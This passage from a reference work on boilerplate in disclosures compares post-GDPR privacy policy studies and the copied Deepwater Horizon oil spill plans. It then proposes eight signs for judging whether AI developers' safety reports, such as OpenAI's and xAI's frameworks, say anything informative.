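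*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared versions of 6,278 English-language policies from before and after the law. The policies came from two slightly overlapping groups of sites, one popular in EU countries and the other popular around the world. Software trained on 115 policies labelled by experts then sorted each passage by subject and detail.

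| | EU group | Worldwide group |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before, in words | 1,936 | 1,709 |
| Average length after, in words | 2,621 | 2,140 |
| Improvement in coverage of how long the site keeps data | 52% | 31% |
| Policies meeting a typical GDPR requirement afterwards (average of seven) | 59% | 58% |
| Policies that became more specific | 25% | 19% |
| Policies that became less specific | 23% | 18% |

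The privacy policies clearly became longer and covered more. Only slightly more of them became more specific than became less specific. More than 58% of the policies that improved their coverage of data retention were still not fully specific about it.

Linden and colleagues think that some companies became less specific because they were trying to cover everything. The Human Rights Campaign, an American advocacy group, added a passage saying that it might release unspecified information if the law required it or if it judged this reasonably necessary to protect people or property. Legacy.com, which publishes obituaries, became more specific. Its old policy listed kinds of personal data it might collect, and the new one added that it got some of them when people registered.

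The specificity figures need some caution. For most of the eight measures, a policy's score is the share of relevant passages that give details, so adding one vague paragraph can lower the score even if the policy keeps every detail. Some of the policies that became "less specific" may therefore contain as much detail as before, in a longer text. Linden and colleagues compared the software's judgements on coverage and the GDPR's requirements with those of experts, who disagreed with the software only slightly more than with each other. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for specificity.

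### A longer record

Privacy policies were getting longer well before the GDPR, which sped up the trend. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) analysed about 910,000 policies from 108,499 sites, using copies saved by the Internet Archive. The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. It also became harder to read, requiring about 12 years of schooling in 2000 and about 13 by 2019.

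The researchers also searched for the phrases that had spread most. Two of the top five were "may include" and "may collect". The share of policies containing each phrase was over 20 percentage points higher at its peak than at its lowest. As in OpenAI's section on outside experts, a sentence with "may" stays true whether or not the company does what it describes. The researchers suggest that policies may be becoming more ambiguous, but left a proper test to later work.

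In *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, Wagner (2022) studied 56,416 different policy texts from 1996 to 2021, mostly from popular websites. Their average length had quadrupled since 2000, with significant increases after both the European and the Californian law. By 2021 the policies were about as hard to read as articles in the *Harvard Law Review*. Wagner also found that companies shared more data with unnamed third parties and gave little specific information about their security measures.

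Wagner concludes that the laws produced "more bloated" policies that describe more invasive practices, without substantially improving people's privacy. Linden and colleagues take a more favourable view, but the results are compatible because a policy can describe an intrusive practice precisely. Wagner mostly examined which practices the policies describe, while Linden and colleagues examined how precisely companies describe them. It is hard to tell from the texts alone whether companies became more intrusive or more candid, since either change would add descriptions of intrusive practices.

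### Whether Americans got European terms

The worldwide group's policies grew by 25%, so the GDPR evidently influenced policies outside Europe, but that doesn't mean people there gained any rights. Two American studies on this question seem at first to contradict each other.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, compared the policies that companies showed to American and European users, classifying the terms by hand. The two policies were the same at 75% of the companies. The study covered 177 companies, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with the two researchers. Many had revised their American policies in ways that seemed to follow the GDPR, such as letting users request copies of their data.

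Frankenreiter collected weekly versions of 693 websites' policies from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were popular in the United States and run by companies outside the EU, and the rest served Germany and Britain. Between April and July 2018 the American policies grew by about 17% and the European ones by about 60%. It is hard to determine with software who benefits from a new clause, so 150 of the American sites' policies were also coded by hand against nine GDPR requirements.

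| American sites in October 2018 | For American users | For European users |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of requirements met, out of nine | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Sites meeting more than half of them | 10 of 150 | 52 of 150 |

In 58 of the 150 policies, Europeans got better terms than Americans. Writing for ProMarket, Frankenreiter called Google and Facebook "outliers, not the norm".

Both results can be right because the 75% figure measures how often companies reuse a text, while Frankenreiter's scores measure how often they extend the rights in it. Two policies can be identical and still reserve rights for Europeans, as Pinterest's did. The samples also differ, since Frankenreiter chose very popular websites and Marotta-Wurgler and Davis chose companies from a range of markets.

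The studies also agree that some protection spread. Frankenreiter found that 44 of the 150 American sites improved their terms for Americans in those six months, although no American law required it, while 10 made them worse. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis don't claim that American policies came to comply fully with the GDPR. In the interview, Davis said that even policies in the EU didn't fully comply.

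They disagree more about the reason. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think their results fit the idea that companies extend the strict rules because following different standards in different parts of the business is expensive. Companies were also more likely to extend the terms that were cheaper to honour.

Frankenreiter tested the cost explanation on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their terms for anybody. Larger sites were more likely to give Americans the same terms as Europeans, and the share of European visitors made no significant difference. If running two systems were the main expense, small sites should be the most likely to treat everyone alike, because they have fewer users over whom to spread it, and so should sites with many European visitors. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to offer the same terms, probably to reassure customers who worry about their privacy.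 Large companies may have hoped to avoid new American laws. The sample is small, though, and some of these explanations are guesses.

Having an office in the EU was the strongest predictor Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found. They suggest that colleagues and in-house lawyers in Europe persuade the American side of the business to take the GDPR seriously. That explanation has more to do with who works at a company than with the cost of two systems.

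A company can avoid most of the cost of writing a second policy, and of honouring the rights in it, by publishing one policy with a clause that limits the expensive rights to Europeans. The policy then describes the rights that the strict law requires but grants them only to people that law covers. This fits neither of the simple predictions about reuse, that companies write to the weakest law or to the strictest. OpenAI did the same when it promised to update its reports after serious incidents, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. Such a clause is still useful to readers elsewhere, who can see what the company is able to do and ask why it doesn't do it for them.

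### How California's rules spread

*A Bilingual Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Policies* (Hosseini, Utz and colleagues, 2024) studied policies in English and German. Companies outside California, and outside the United States, added Californian material to their English policies but not to their German ones. The most likely reason is that the English text also served Americans and the German text didn't. If so, a German reader of the English version would have found a description of Californian rights that didn't apply to them.

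California also shows that standard wording can be useful. The law required a link titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" so that people could recognise it on any site. Hosseini and colleagues found more than 60 other versions of the title. These variations only made the link harder to find. Most sites didn't adopt the requirements until the stronger law took effect in 2023. The required title is boilerplate because it is the same on every site, but visitors who see the link know that they can opt out.

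An earlier study that Hosseini and colleagues describe found the link on 9,838 of 497,870 English-language sites in 2020. The figure is low partly because the law doesn't apply to most websites. Some sites that had the link hid it from visitors outside California, so varying a link by location can't have been very difficult.

### Whether the policies were true

A specific policy can still be false. Frankenreiter treats policies as a fairly good guide to what companies do. A company that treats users worse than its policy promises takes a legal risk, and privacy professionals told Frankenreiter that companies hardly ever treat users better than their policies say. But researchers who compared policies with actual data flows found some policies inaccurate despite the legal risk. Wagner cites a study in which 40% of mobile apps behaved inconsistently with their own policies.

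*Privacy Policies over Time* makes a similar comparison for web beacons, invisible images that report when someone opens a page. Another team had found beacons on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites, but only 25.8% of the policies from 2019 mentioned them. The two figures cover different sets of sites, and about a fifth of sites link to another company's policy, which might describe the beacons. These caveats probably don't explain a gap of almost 70 points. Cookies, which most people have heard of, appeared in policies about as often as on websites.

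The choices that policies offer don't always work either. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (2022) tested what happened after users opted out under laws such as the GDPR and the Californian act. Companies often still collected and shared the data, and several advertising platforms ignored the user's choice. A policy that accurately describes how to opt out can therefore mislead people about the result.

The GDPR's effect on tracking is less clear. Degeling and colleagues found no significant change in the average number of tracking services on European sites, which was 3.5 in January 2018, but about 150 sites stopped using trackers and 37 began to wait for consent. So most companies don't seem to have changed much else while rewriting their policies.

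Consent banners make it hard to measure whether tracking fell after May 2018. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) explains that a program that never clicks "accept" misses any trackers that load after consent. Tracking then appears to fall even where it hasn't. This error can't explain why Degeling and colleagues found no fall, since it would have made their results show one.

Frankenreiter considers a study by Peukert and colleagues perhaps the best evidence that European rules spread abroad because of their cost. They found that websites used fewer outside services after the GDPR, even for visits that the law didn't cover. If that is right, some Americans got more privacy without any mention of it in the privacy policies, and a researcher who read only the policies would have missed it.

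Outsiders can make these comparisons only because a browser records the connections a page opens. They can't see what a company does with data on its own servers. "We delete your search history after 18 months" would be a specific and informative promise, but a visitor couldn't check whether the company deletes the data.

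## Oil spill plans copied from one region to another

Companies that drill for oil off the American coast must have a government-approved plan for dealing with a spill. Few of these plans are seriously tested, but BP's was after 20 April 2010, when its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The accident killed 11 workers and injured 17, and oil was still pouring into the sea eight weeks later.

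On 15 June a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce questioned the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Shell and BP's American business. The committee had obtained the five companies' Gulf spill plans the week before and compared them.

### How much of the plans matched

Each plan was at least 500 pages long. The subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, said that their content was "90 percent identical" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, transcript, 2010). He didn't explain how the committee arrived at this figure, so it is safer to treat it as an impression than as a measurement like the phrase counts for annual reports.

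Waxman (2010), chairman of the full committee, gave firmer evidence in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman*, where he compared a passage from BP's plan with one from ExxonMobil's. In both, the company promises to "activate the Oil Spill Response Plan and assemble a team of technical experts" if nobody can control the source of a spill, and only the company's name differs. Waxman said the Chevron and ConocoPhillips plans matched too.

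One contractor, The Response Group, wrote all five plans and, according to Waxman, called them "cookie cutter" plans. The contractor's copyright line is on BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), and its address is on the front of ExxonMobil's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009).

Some of the plans also shared mistakes. Four listed walruses among the animals to protect. AP's *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* reported that BP also listed sea otters, sea lions and seals, none of which lives near the Gulf. Three plans named Peter Lutz, a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, as someone to call for help.

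| | Lists walruses | Lists Lutz | Spill the company said it could handle, in barrels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Yes | Yes | 250,000 |
| ExxonMobil | Yes | Yes | Over 150,000 |
| ConocoPhillips | Yes | Yes | Waxman gave no figure |
| Chevron | Yes | No | Over 200,000 |
| Shell | No | No | Over 200,000 |

Shell's plan came from the same contractor but had neither mistake, so using the contractor's standard text didn't make the mistakes inevitable.

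### Harmless shared text and facts that were false in the Gulf

Much of the shared text was accurate. All five plans listed the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into small droplets, because all five companies relied on the same stock in Kiln, Mississippi. The entry is informative, since the companies would have had to change it if the supplier had moved the chemical.

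The passage about activating the plan is true of every company but gives the reader almost no information. It is also circular, because the company's plan for an uncontrolled spill is to activate its spill plan. The passage would be no more useful if each company had written it in its own words.

Listing walruses in a plan for the Gulf is a worse kind of copying, because the list may be correct for Alaska, or for American waters as a whole, but is false for the Gulf. Before reusing a sentence like this, a company has to check whether it is true in the new place.

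The walrus entry probably did little damage, but wrong contact details could delay responders. AP found that BP had the wrong names and numbers for several marine life specialists at Texas A&M University, and that its numbers for the Louisiana and Florida offices that help stranded marine mammals no longer worked. These details could have gone out of date even in a plan that nobody had copied. But BP had revised its plan in June 2009, four years after Lutz died, so a recent revision date did not prove that anyone had checked the contents.

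### The companies' defence

ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called the walruses an embarrassment. He said they came from a broad study of marine mammals used to prepare regional plans, and that regulations prescribed much of the plans' content. Chevron's John Watson also pointed to guidelines from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the agency that then regulated offshore drilling.

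MMS (2006) had sent operators a notice on how to prepare a regional plan for the Gulf. Those instructions explain why the plans had similar headings and perhaps some of the same text. They do little to justify including walruses in a Gulf plan, since a regional plan is supposed to cover one region.

Tillerson and James Mulva of ConocoPhillips said that Lutz's institution mattered more than Lutz himself. That is reasonable if the phone number still reaches someone who can help. Mulva also admitted that companies needed to update the plans more often.

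Tillerson's best argument was that the plans look the same because "they call upon the same resources to respond". Oil companies share boats, skimmers (machines that collect oil from the surface) and floating barriers, and all five companies had contracts with the Marine Spill Response Corporation. Tillerson thought there should be one unified plan, because it doesn't matter whose well has the problem. This seems right for the parts about equipment, since five different descriptions of the same boats would only confuse the people who had to use them.

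But sharing equipment also creates a weakness that is hard to see in any single plan. Each company could truthfully count the same boats, even though those boats couldn't clean up two large spills at once. The regulator had everyone's plans, so it was in a good position to notice the overlap. Representative Mike Doyle told the hearing that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had warned that the government could not handle a second spill at the same time.

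### The spill in the plan and the spill in the Gulf

BP had planned for a much bigger spill than the one that occurred. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) notes that the company's worst case was an exploratory well releasing up to 250,000 barrels a day, and that BP suggested it could handle even that. At the hearing, lawmakers put the actual flow at up to 40,000 barrels a day.

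The Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama set up to investigate the disaster, published its *Final Report* in January 2011. In a passage reproduced as IADC's *BP's Role*, the commission writes that BP claimed its contractors' vessels could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, almost ten times the highest estimate of the flow, but the contractors were "quickly outmatched". BP also had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except to drill a relief well, which takes months. Within a week of the explosion, it was adapting shallow-water equipment and designing new devices.

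The way companies calculated recovery capacity probably explains part of the gap. A skimmer that can pump a great deal of oil collects far less when the oil is thin and scattered. The regulator later developed a calculator that accounts for how fast the equipment can reach the oil. According to BSEE, the bureau that now oversees spill plans, the calculator assesses the whole system rather than a single part such as a skimmer or pump. Outside reviewers judged the calculator a significant improvement on the older measure.

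Tillerson conceded at the hearing that when large blowouts happen, "we are not well equipped to deal with them". But ExxonMobil had told the committee that it was prepared to meet all the commitments in its permits, including those for the worst case. Tillerson stood by this because the permits didn't guarantee that oil would stay off the shore, and the company had promised only to respond "to the maximum extent practicable". He said the worst-case figure was included because MMS and the Coast Guard required companies to calculate it by their methods.

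ExxonMobil's plan gave a precise figure for the size of the spill, but the figure gave readers little idea of how much oil the company could stop. The plan also made a promise that almost any response would satisfy.

BP's Lamar McKay defended the plans as the foundation of a response that had been "pretty effective" on the water. A Coast Guard review partly supports him. It found that the national response system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990, but that planning for an uncontrolled release from a drilling operation had deficiencies. It also found that public and private investment in preparedness had fallen over the previous decade. The plans may have been good enough for ordinary spills, which responders had practised on.

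### How the plans got approved

MMS approved BP's plan with its reference to walruses. In *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, the watchdog group PEER takes the errors as a sign that no regulator seriously read the plan. PEER also says it had no information on how to cope with a deepwater blowout. Officials may instead have read the plan only to see whether each required section was there. Either way, they didn't check whether the contents were true, which in Lutz's case would have taken one phone call.

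Few others had a chance to catch the mistakes. Lawmakers noted at another U.S. House hearing that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, had no role in reviewing plans for this type of disaster.

MMS was also short of staff. *A New Horizon* (2010), by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, drew on interviews with more than 140 MMS employees. It reported that the New Orleans district received ten more applications a week to modify wells than it could process, and that the Gulf offices had no standard way of reviewing them. The investigators found no evidence that overwork had led to improper approvals, though they thought it made mistakes more likely. These findings concern drilling permits, so they only suggest how the agency might have handled spill plans.

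### Which failures came from copying

| Failure | Main cause | Would separately written plans have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Walruses in four Gulf plans | Companies reused a list without checking it against the region | Probably |
| A dead expert in three plans | Nobody updated a shared contact list | Perhaps, though a company's own list can go out of date too |
| Recovery capacity far above what responders achieved | Companies relied on calculations that no comparable spill had tested | No |
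| No proven way to stop a deepwater blowout, except a relief well | The industry hadn't developed one | No |
| The same boats in every plan | The companies shared a contractor | No |
| Errors that survived approval | The regulator didn't check the facts | No |

Copying caused the most ridiculous errors in the plans, but not the ones that left oil on the beaches. It did spread each mistake to several companies. It may also have discouraged new ideas, since companies that buy the same plan have less reason to ask whether it would work. More original writing would not have made up for the companies' low spending on research into safety, accident prevention and spill response, which Markey put at an average of $20 million a year.

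The original material in ExxonMobil's plan was mostly about the press. Representative Bart Stupak told the hearing that the company had a 40-page appendix on dealing with the media, compared with nine pages on removing oil and five on protecting wildlife and other resources. The other four companies had only short media sections. ExxonMobil had drafted 13 press releases and an answer for reporters who asked about criminal charges: "This was clearly an accident". The company wrote this answer before there was an accident to describe, so it is boilerplate even though no other company used it.

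### What regulators changed

Three days after the hearing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar abolished MMS and transferred its work to a new bureau (OCS Safety Oversight Board, 2010). The department later gave responsibility for spill plans to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

New notices in 2010 required companies to estimate their worst-case spill, how long a response would take and how much oil they could clean up. In its *Offshore Drilling Safety Report* (2011), the campaign group Oceana objected that the regulator had set no numerical standards for judging these estimates, so it still approved applications if they were complete, however poor the estimates.

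Later changes dealt with accuracy more directly. According to BSEE's 2016 page *Oil Spill Response Plans*, staff must verify that the details in each plan are correct and current. This takes a lot of checking, because many plans still exceeded 500 pages. BSEE's *Oil Spill Preparedness Division Manual* (2017) separates plan review from exercises and equipment verification, which can find problems that reviewers can't find by reading a plan.

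Regulators also began to treat regions differently. In the Federal Register (2016), the Interior Department published a drilling rule for only the Beaufort and Chukchi Seas off Alaska, citing their extreme conditions, remoteness and lack of infrastructure. BSEE's *Spatial Temporal Profiles and Best Management Practices User Guide* (2023) describes the Gulf's sensitive species, including Rice's whale, the sperm whale and the West Indian manatee, and how oil would affect them. Companies can copy from these profiles and still describe the region accurately, as long as the bureau keeps them current.

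### Limits of the comparison with AI

This case involves one accident and one regulator, and the committee that compared the plans was looking for fault. The oil companies shared text with each other and used material from outside the region, all under one federal law, whereas AI developers mostly reuse their own text under several laws.

Oil companies did have an arrangement closer to writing one report for several laws. According to a 2012 paperwork statement from BSEE, the federal offshore regulator, an operator in state waters could also submit its state-approved plan to BSEE, with proof of approval and an assurance that it met several basic federal requirements. The coast and its wildlife are the same for both authorities, so this kind of reuse wouldn't lead to errors like listing walruses in a plan for the Gulf. The closest AI counterpart to that error is reusing an evaluation for a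 different model, as in the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think.

The untested recovery figures may be more relevant to AI than the walruses, because a developer can describe its safeguards accurately and in its own words without knowing whether they would work in a real emergency. But AI developers can pay outsiders to attack their safeguards before a release and publish the results, while an oil company can't stage a deepwater blowout to test its plan.

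## How to tell whether a safety report says anything

Anyone who knew the Gulf could have seen that the walruses in BP's spill plan were a mistake. Mistakes in AI safety reports are rarely so obvious, so readers need other ways to tell an informative passage from an empty one. The eight signs below are this reference's own proposal, based on the cases from AI companies and older fields. Nobody has tested them on a large collection of reports.

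### Eight signs

1. Could a competitor sign the sentence unchanged? To find out, put another company's name in it and ask whether it would still be true. Any developer could sign OpenAI's section on outside experts, because every sentence in it uses "may". The test is unfair to facts that companies really do share. All five oil companies listed the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant, and all five were right.

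2. Are there numbers, with a limit and the test conditions? A score means little unless the company also gives the score that would have worried it and explains how it ran the test. xAI's limit on lying was precise enough for a blogger to catch a breach within days. A later Grok model met the same limit or missed it depending on whether it reasoned before answering. Precise numbers can also be beside the point, like ExxonMobil's figure for a spill that it wasn't equipped to clean up.

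3. Does the text change when the model or the facts change? A reader can compare two versions and list what happened in between. BP revised its spill plan four years after Peter Lutz died and still gave Lutz as a contact. However, companies also change wording when nothing about the model has changed. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a company's risk threshold but seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold.

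4. Does the company report a failure or an unwelcome result? Anthropic did when it disclosed that its classifiers hadn't run on 133 million exchanges. No other company could have copied that passage. But a company can admit to small faults and leave out a large one, and one that never looks for faults will have none to admit.

5. Does the company connect its results to a decision, and say who made it? OpenAI and xAI open their governance sections with nearly the same two sentences. OpenAI then names the company responsible in each jurisdiction and the board that oversees risk in Europe. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the section ends after the shared sentences. Names can mislead too, since a job title doesn't show that the person holding it can stop a release.

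6. What is left after a reader deletes the text that other filings share? The committee that compared the spill plans found one promise that differed only in the company's name. Deleting that promise would have cost readers nothing. This sign misses vague sentences that a company wrote itself, which seem to be common in the risk factors of American annual reports. It also penalises shared definitions, which help readers compare companies.

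7. Does the company describe and justify its redactions? A reader should be able to tell what sort of information is missing and why. Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in its Risk Reports since July. But a company that writes vaguely has nothing to black out, so a report with twenty redactions may be more informative than one with none.

8. Can an outsider check a claim, and has anyone done so? METR checked Anthropic's argument about automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support it. Forecasts are easy to check once enough time has passed. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have already reached. Neither OpenAI nor xAI gives such an estimate in its public framework, though they may send one to the AI Office. Outsiders also tend to check what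 is easy to reach, so a claim that has survived a check may not be the one that matters most.

### Counting shared phrases in two passages

OpenAI's governance framework and xAI's June framework each have a passage on how the company decides whether residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, is acceptable. OpenAI's passage has 164 words in five sentences, and xAI's has 75 words in three.

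The count uses the same overlapping four-word phrases that researchers use on annual reports. It ignores capitals and punctuation and treats a hyphenated term as one word, so a sentence of 24 words gives 21 phrases. For example, both opening sentences contain the words "systemic risks that remain within acceptable levels and". Those eight words give five shared phrases:

- systemic risks that remain
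- risks that remain within
- that remain within acceptable
- remain within acceptable levels
- within acceptable levels and

After that the two companies' wording differs, so the opening sentences share nothing else.

| What the sentence is about | Phrases in OpenAI's passage | Phrases in xAI's passage | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tests to judge whether risks are acceptable | 21 | 19 | 5 |
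| Why one round of testing may underestimate a model | 40 | No such sentence | 0 |
| What the company weighs when it considers residual risk | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Reviewing the risk tiers and adding safety margins | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Past cases where the company couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold | 41 | No such sentence | 0 |
| Total | 149 | 66 | 52 |

The last step is to divide the number of shared words by the length of each passage. The shared phrases make up 52 of xAI's 66 words, or 79%, but only 35% of OpenAI's passage, which is longer at 149 words. The annual-report studies use a stricter rule that counts every word of a sentence containing a shared phrase. By that rule, the overlap is 100% for xAI and 47% for OpenAI. The annual-report researchers looked for phrases that most companies use, whereas comparing two documents can only show that they share text.

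OpenAI published its framework on 28 May and xAI's took effect on 30 June, so xAI probably borrowed from OpenAI, though both may have used a common source. If xAI did borrow, it left out the two most informative sentences. In one, OpenAI says it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may bring out more. In the other, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

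xAI's next paragraph follows OpenAI's in the same way. Both companies write that they confirm test results with other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's list goes on to consultations with experts and "resource-intensive third party evaluations". xAI's list stops at red-teaming.

Whoever adapted the text seems to have removed claims that xAI couldn't or didn't want to make, so a reader who compares the two frameworks can learn something from what is missing. But xAI kept the sentence about reviewing its risk tiers, even though it has no risk tiers.

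OpenAI may have made a similar mistake when it mentioned an undefined risk tier for harmful manipulation. It calls the tier "subject to further research and may be substantially changed over time". Google DeepMind had published the same eleven words six weeks earlier about its own capability level for manipulation, which it does define. If OpenAI adapted Google DeepMind's sentence, that would explain why it refers to a tier it never defined.

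### Scoring the two passages

In this table, 1 means that a passage shows the sign, ½ that it partly does, and 0 that it doesn't.

| Sign | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor couldn't sign it | ½: only a company that had made such decisions could sign the last sentence | 0: two of the three sentences match OpenAI's word for word |
| Numbers with limits and test conditions | 0 | 0 |
| Changes with the facts | ½: the last sentence describes past decisions | 0: it would fit any model |
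| Failure or unwelcome result | ½: OpenAI admits that it couldn't always rule out a dangerous ability | 0 |
| Decision and decision-maker | ½: a decision, but nobody's name | 0 |
| Something left after deleting shared text | 1: two full sentences | 0: little more than a claim that its tests are "rigorous" |
| Redactions explained | No marked redactions | No marked redactions |
| An outsider can check it | ½: the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes such a case | 0: xAI doesn't define the tiers |
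| Total, out of 7 | 3½ | 0 |

Another reader could reasonably change some of the half marks. Trained annotators often disagreed about vagueness in Australian forced-labour statements, and the eight signs leave more to judgement than the annotators' instructions did. But the gap between the two passages is wide enough that a few changes would not close it.

These scores apply only to the two passages. OpenAI would score badly on its section about outside experts. xAI would have scored better six months earlier, because its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still contained numerical limits.

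The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) offers mild support for the scoring. Its reviewers ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its varied use of outside testers. They gave xAI a failing grade overall, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The support is only mild because the reviewers graded whole companies and their evidence predates xAI's June text.

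### When overlapping text is informative

A high overlap doesn't always mean that a passage is empty. Suppose a company writes this sentence (invented) in a release report:

> Of the 100 questions in the virology test, the model answered 12 correctly, and our limit for release is 30.

The company reuses the sentence for its next model and changes only the number, from 12 to 41. Each 20-word sentence contains 17 four-word phrases. Four of those include the changed number and the other 13 are the same, so the overlap is 76%, almost as high as the 79% for xAI's passage. But the first model is below the limit and the second is above it, so a reader still learns the most important fact about each.

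*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting test results that works in the same way. Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three existing models using what they could find in the developers' reports, with the same headings on every card.

| Heading on the card | OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Languages tested | 1 | 63 |
| Score on IFEval, a test of following instructions | 72.3 | 81.2 |
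| Safety tests | 80.6 on one test | None found |
| Outside risk assessment | None found | None found |

The empty boxes are informative because their headings show what should have been there. In a free-form model card, a reader could easily miss that the developer had reported no safety tests. Standard headings don't make every figure comparable, though. The first model was given extra training to follow instructions, while the second is a base model without that training, and the cards record different ways of prompting them. A reader who compared only the two IFEval scores would miss these differences.

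### Existing reporting standards

In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. McCaslin's team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and included a three-page template. STREAM covers tests in more detail than the eight signs do, but it applies only to test results, so a reader would still need other ways to judge what a company writes about its security or governance.

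EvalCards covers more subjects in less depth. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on problems with evaluation reports and sorted the problems into three groups: difficulty repeating the tests, difficulty finding and understanding the results, and difficulty holding the developer to account. On the card, the developer lists the test, the measure, the score and the prompting method for each ability. A separate part of the card names any outside evaluator and links to its report.

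The sample cards have no box for the score that would count as dangerous or for what the developer decided. A developer could fill in a card completely and still leave readers unsure whether 80.6 on a safety test is good enough. Adding a column for the dangerous score would fix part of this.

EvalCards includes a way to challenge a claim, a useful feature that the eight signs leave out. Dhar and colleagues want developers to link to a form for disputing results, name the team that will reply and publish a timetable for decisions. Such a procedure would have given the Midas Project a better place than Google's press office to send its question during the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think.

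The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets standards for tests. A test is rigorous if its results are accurate in the test setting, fairly indicate how the model behaves elsewhere, and can be reproduced by other researchers. The Code suggests ways to show this, such as using large enough samples or documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. A company that published how it followed these suggestions would show that its results are meaningful. But the Code lets companies limit their published summaries to high-level descriptions of the results.

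Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for models whose weights anyone can download. Its most distinctive question is about heritage, their term for which earlier models shaped the new one, for instance by generating its training data. Developers rarely disclose this in a standard way, so someone building on a model can't tell whether its safety behaviour comes from the developer's own training or from another company's model. The answer differs from model to model, so it would be hard to copy from another report.

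### A layout for several laws

A company could keep most of the savings from reuse, and keep its report informative, by dividing the report into three parts.

| Part | Contents | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | Tests, results, limits, safeguards and decisions, written once | "The model completed 7 of 12 steps. Our limit is 5, so the head of safety delayed the release." |
| A page or two for each jurisdiction | Which core passages meet which requirement; terms and promises that apply only there | "California counts serious injuries as well as deaths. See section 4." |
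| Dated record of changes | What changed and why; which reused passages someone checked | "3 March: checked the list of known limitations against the new model and added two." |

The core contains facts that don't depend on the law, so the company has no reason to write them twice.

The short parts avoid a problem with shared definitions. OpenAI's combined definition doesn't mention serious injuries, which SB 53 counts along with deaths, according to the California Assembly's analysis. On a separate California page, OpenAI could have used the law's own definition and kept its general one in the core. The short parts also suit promises that apply in only one jurisdiction, such as OpenAI's promise in the EU to update its reports after serious incidents.

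METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) marks the legal source of each passage. Its key also distinguishes the Code's specific requirements from METR's own interpretation of a more general one. A company could do the same and show where it is guessing what the law means.

The pages for the American state laws would probably be nearly identical. Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that California, New York and Illinois are moving the country towards a common baseline. One page could serve all three states, with a few lines on New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the Illinois audit.

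The Code already requires a record of changes to safety frameworks, with the date, a version number, and an explanation of how and why the company updated the text. This proposal extends the requirement to release reports and adds an entry for each reused passage that someone checked and left unchanged. Without these entries, readers can't tell whether Google rechecked the known limitations of Gemini 3 Pro before referring to them in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Keeping the record also reminds the company to check. BP's staff might have called Lutz's number if they had been required to record the call.

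Nothing in the laws seems to prevent this layout. SB 53 lets a company put the required information in a larger document, and signatories of the Code needn't duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. The layout wouldn't stop a company from filling the core with boilerplate, but it would make the boilerplate easier to see, mainly because the company would have to either describe a check in the record of changes or leave a blank.

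### If companies learn to imitate the signs

Once companies know what readers look for, they can write their reports to match. A company could publish exact results from tests that are too easy to reveal anything, set a limit that no model will reach, or admit to a harmless fault. Researchers found that emissions later grew faster at companies with vaguer climate commitments, but those companies weren't trying to score well on the researchers' measure. If investors began to use the measure, some companies would probably make their promises more specific without cutting emissions.

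Some of the signs are harder to fake because faking them exposes the company to legal risk. A company that reports the result of a test it never ran is lying, and SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A claim like "We conduct rigorous evaluations" carries much less of that risk. So a company that wants to show these signs without lying has to run some tests and publish some results, which is better than boilerplate.

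Selective reporting is a more serious problem. A company could run twenty tests, publish the six that look best, and describe all six accurately. The report would show several signs of being informative, but readers would have no way to know about the other fourteen tests. Companies could avoid this suspicion by naming their tests and limits in the framework before training the model, as medical researchers register a trial before starting it. xAI came close in December 2025, when it named four tests of dangerous abilities in its framework, but it has since removed the names.

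The signs are therefore more reliable for finding empty passages than for confirming good ones. A sentence that any competitor could have written, with no number and nothing to check, is almost certainly uninformative. Readers can check a passage that shows all eight signs, but it may still be wrong.

### What outside checks could add

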